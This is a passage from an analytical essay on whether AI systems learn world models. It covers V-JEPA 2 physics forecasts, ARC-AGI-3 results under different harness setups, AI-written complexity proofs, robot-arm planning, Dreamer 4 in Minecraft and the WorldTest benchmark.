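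More recently, Christou and colleagues tested the latent prediction that LeCun favours. They trained a small version of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, from scratch on images of pendulums and springs. From two images, the model forecast the next 20 seconds. For a simple pendulum, its typical error was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees, and its forecasts lost the pendulum's regular swing. A second version used the same visual network to find the starting position and speed, then passed them to a component that had learned the equations of motion. Its error was 0.22 radians, or about 13 degrees.

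Both versions made identical forecasts in latent space, so the gain came entirely from the added component. Its designers gave it the formula for kinetic energy and trained it on true positions, speeds and accelerations from the simulator. When they trained another component on the same information without building in energy, its error was only about 15% higher, so most of the improvement came from forecasting with explicit positions and speeds, and much less from the physics of energy. The original component also did worse when conditions changed. On a damped pendulum with a longer rod than in training, its error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74, though the purely visual forecast's error was still much higher, at 9.91.

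This suggests that predicting in latent space does not automatically produce good mechanics, but the evidence is limited because the networks were small and learned each system from just 200 short simulations.

### From small networks to frontier systems

The orbit network shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law. But it doesn't establish whether the largest models lack such laws, because it was trained only on coordinates, whereas a frontier language model has trained on many explanations of Newton's law and can write a program that applies it.

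Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the other 440 values. They told the models that the Sun was at the origin, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers were poor, although someone who suspected gravity could have written F = k/r², found k from one of the ten known values and calculated the rest.

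All three models could have produced Newton's law if prompted, so the test mainly measured whether they recognised that it applied. Failing to recognise this is a weakness, especially in a system meant to do science. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

The 2024 paper found a similar gap in language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly. Yet when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was only 0.21, even though the puzzles had just three people and three seats. A large general model can therefore have the same kind of inconsistency as the taxi network. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the result doesn't show how common the problem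 is today.

An advantage of small networks is that researchers know both the true rules and everything in the training data. A frontier model's correct answer about orbits could come from a textbook, a formula fitted on the spot or a real simulation. To tell these apart, researchers could generate orbits under an invented law, such as a force that falls with the cube of the distance, and ask the model to predict what happens after a collision. Neither a textbook answer for ordinary gravity nor a continuation of the path before the collision would be correct.

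## How the approaches compare on unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on small video games whose rules its designers made up, so no textbook describes them. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. According to the paper that introduced the test, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win.

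A game code-named cd82 shows a container of paint and, in the top left corner, a target picture. One action turns the container and another applies the paint. The player must work out that the goal is to copy the picture, and that the container must face the right way before the paint is applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on this game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth move and the effect of the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as a sand simulation.

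ARC Prize calls this kind of failure a false world model. Opus had learned part of the transition function, the effects of single actions, but not the rule that connected them. It also hadn't learned the aim, which no transition function contains. A model can also win a level with an incorrect world model. In a game called ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

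The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is 40 actions and an AI takes 80, it gets (40/80)² = 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, matching the human baseline on the first level and then getting stuck earns 1/15, or 6.7%. The best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, which is equivalent to getting that 6.7% in one game out of 13 and nothing in the rest. At least two of the ten human testers finished each game, which is the basis for saying that people can solve 100% of them.

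By November the picture was completely different. ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 did better there, with 79%, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. (ARC Prize's list also has a score of 97.7% for Fable, presumably with a setup adapted to Anthropic's models.)

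### What the two setups change

The setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the written notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups at several levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

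| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort with its memory intact than at the highest effort without it. So most of its failures on the standard setup seem to come from losing earlier conclusions rather than from being unable to reach them.

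Companies and testers have argued about which setup is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but in the summer OpenAI ran it with the extra memory and claimed a higher score than Claude Opus 5, which then led the official ranking with 30.2%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the way to compare companies fairly, though it now publishes both scores. The setup with extra memory looks fairer for comparing models with people, since people can remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

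Astra's notes look a lot like a world model. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, its position, what it was carrying and its direction. Other notes listed what each control did, or a sequence of changes to make. On the adapted setup, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. It is hard to see how a system could do that without predicting the effects of its actions. Luck doesn't explain this result, because the designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

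Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, took this as vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and complains that little is known about how the system works. The notes support his view that symbolic models are useful, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers must build a module for such models, since Astra made up its notation as it played.

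### World models written as code

Some setups also give the model a computer. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a programming environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), Opus scored 96.2% on the 25 public games. Berman's instructions didn't mention world models, but Opus wrote 269 programs, including search functions for 23 games and working simulators for nine.

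Such a simulator is an explicit world model, like the one in LeCun's design, except that a language model writes it during the task instead of learning it in training. Opus finished 24 games, so it must have finished at least 15 without a full simulator. The search functions probably contained some of the rules, though, because a search has to compute where each move leads.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* and required the explicit model. In their system, Schema, a language model decides what the objects in a game are, writes the rules as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol has played the public games under all three conditions.

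| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Berman's, with a computer and a log | 73.7% |
| Schema, with a compulsory program of the rules | 95.4% |

This is about the closest thing to a like-for-like test of an explicit world model, and the explicit model does well, but the comparison is imperfect. Berman's setup adds a memory as well as a computer, and Schema used a higher reasoning effort to replay any game with a score below 80, then kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

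Two months after Sol's release, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder private games without being told to write a simulator. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official runs, although *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a model could be using tools behind its provider's interface. So the explicit world model seems to have made up for a weakness that the next generation of language models mostly didn't have.

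Astra still wrote simulators when it could. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened. This process closely resembles the loop in LeCun's planner.

Code may also be cheaper. Berman's run with Opus cost $540, or about $22 a game, partly because the model could reuse a function thousands of times once it had written it. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The models and games were different, so the ratio means little, but it fits the view that an explicit world model can be the quickest route even where it isn't the only one. (ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.)

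### Whether the models had practised

A rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months may mean that companies trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its two earlier tests. During one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones. A company can't memorise games it has never seen, but it could generate thousands of others and train a model to get good at small grid games in general. The model would still have to work out each new game's rules, but its score would exaggerate how well it copes with other kinds of unfamiliar tasks.

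Purpose-built systems show that a high score doesn't require general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, though the competition has its own set of games. But help designed for particular games transfers badly. One early add-on raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

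Unlike most of life, the games also have fixed rules, no element of chance, and a definite way to win. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that a language model can acquire a working model of a new environment in a few dozen moves. The survey *World Models* lists weak causal reasoning and trouble with long plans among the limitations of language models. However, its examples are GPT-4 and o1, and the description fits the models of late 2026 poorly.

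### Proofs without a model of the physical world

Mathematics is a harder test of abstract reasoning than a grid game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve open problems. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs on his blog that month.

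The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-by-20 table. The minus signs in the determinant make possible a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps at that size. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. Both companies published versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

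None of these proofs depended on a separate model of the physical world, which suggests that abstract reasoning can develop without one.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and many mathematical ideas, such as distance and symmetry, began with physical things. The models may have learned those ideas without needing the experience behind them. They may also have an implicit model of the physical world that helps with mathematics, since the proofs show only that nobody had to build one as a separate component.

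Mathematics is unusually well suited to these systems because, like Go, it has exact rules, which a program such as Lean can apply to each step of a proof. In effect, people have already written the transition function. Nobody has written one for a kitchen, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a robot can do without a learned world model.

### Robots with and without a world model

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known test of LeCun's joint-embedding architecture on real robots. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it what a robot arm's actions do. To carry out a task, the system gets a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture in latent space.

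The world model V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that goes from images to actions without planning, succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials.

Planning may not be the only reason for this large gap on identical tasks. V-JEPA 2 had learned from far more video, and Octo from far more robot recordings. The researchers also gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup, so it didn't have to find those subgoals itself, which is the part of planning that LeCun calls the most mysterious.

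The same study compared two kinds of world model, V-JEPA 2 and Nvidia's video generator Cosmos. Planning each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos, which also worked less well. This supports LeCun's complaint that generating every pixel is wasteful, at least for a robot that has to decide quickly.

Removing the world model and leaving the rest of the system unchanged is a cleaner test of what the model contributes, as in the comparison where World Action Planner did better. Such a test can show that a particular system benefits from its world model, but it can't rule out that a different system with more training data would do as well without one.

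Figure's Helix 2.5, which relies on a reactive policy, finished 56% of its household tasks in homes it had not seen, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup. These rates don't show which approach is better, because household tasks such as making a bed take many steps. If a task has ten steps, a robot needs to get each one right about 94% of the time to finish 56% of its attempts. At 80% per step, it would finish about 11%.

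Language models have recently become competitors too. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, which tests how well an AI can use camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 beat the other leading language models and most of the systems built specifically to control robots, even though it had no explicit training on some of the robot tasks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' own robotics test. The test is still a preview, and Artificial Analysis is already making it harder.

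These results weaken LeCun's argument that the lack of domestic robots shows what language models are missing. A general model that outperforms most specialists has evidently learned something useful about space and movement. But some specialists still beat it, and tests on simulated robots don't show how well it would handle real objects. Speed is another problem. A model that takes several seconds to respond can plan where to put a glass, but it is too slow to catch one that falls.

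### Practising in an imagined world

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, an agent trained with a world model. They trained the world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play from Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and make tools from them. The agent then practised inside the model and did not play the real game until the final test.

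Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A player must use wood to make a pickaxe that can mine stone, then stone to make one that can mine iron, then iron to make one that can mine diamonds. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to get diamonds from recordings alone. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

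With a success rate of 0.7%, the method is far from reliable. The comparison with other agents is more informative, because several of them learned from the same recordings by imitation and none got a diamond. Practice in the world model seems to have added something the recordings alone didn't provide. This is good evidence that world models are useful where real practice is expensive or dangerous. It is less relevant to unfamiliar tasks, since Dreamer 4 had seen thousands of hours of the game it was tested on.

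Google DeepMind hopes that Genie will remove this restriction by generating new worlds to practise in. In 2025, it put SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, into worlds that Genie 3 had generated. Genie 3 wasn't given SIMA's goals and only predicted what SIMA would see after each action. SIMA could pursue goals in these worlds, which shows that they are consistent enough to act in for a while. The case for Genie as a route to AGI also requires evidence that agents that practise in its worlds do better in real places, or at least in games that Genie didn't generate, than agents that use the same computing power to practise in ordinary simulators.

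### A test that any kind of system could take

These systems have not been tested on the same tasks. V-JEPA 2 moved cups, Dreamer 4 dug for diamonds and Astra solved puzzles. ARC Prize's list of results from June to November 2026 includes neither a JEPA nor a Dreamer agent. The systems also differ greatly in data and computing power, and the language models come from companies that spend far more on training than any robotics laboratory. If Astra beats a small latent predictor at a puzzle, the reason could be its architecture, its size or the amount of text it was trained on.

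The 2025 paper *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, by Archana Warrier and colleagues, proposes WorldTest, which aims to make the comparison fairer. A system first explores an environment with no score or goal, and without knowing what challenge will follow. It then faces that challenge in a related environment. Because WorldTest scores only behaviour, a language model, a JEPA and a person could all take it.

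WorldTest separates learning a model from using it for one particular purpose. An ARC-AGI-3 score combines exploring, modelling, guessing the aim and planning, so a player with a perfect model of the rules can still fail by pursuing the wrong aim. AutumnBench, the first set of tests built on WorldTest, has 43 small grid worlds and three kinds of challenge: filling in a hidden part of what happened, reaching a given arrangement, and noticing when one of the rules has changed.

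The third challenge reveals the most about how the approaches differ. Suppose that in one world a click grows a plant only next to water, and then the rule changes so that plants grow anywhere. A system that only remembers successful clicks would not detect the change, because clicking next to water still works. A system that has learned the old rule would detect it when the first plant on dry ground contradicts its prediction.

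Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three leading 2025 models, and the people did better. More computing power helped the models in some of the test worlds but not in others. People also restarted the worlds more often than the models did, which let them repeat an experiment from a known starting point. This suggests that the models did worse partly because they explored poorly. Even a system that learns well from what it sees can't learn a rule if it never runs the right experiment.

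Those scores are now a poor guide to what language models can do, because the three models are a generation older than the ones that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. How few actions Astra needs suggests that exploration has improved a great deal since then. But ARC-AGI-3 rewards winning quickly, so a player may never learn the rules that don't matter for winning. Running AutumnBench again with Astra, Fable and an agent like Dreamer, all with the same number of actions to explore, would show how much of each world they had learned.
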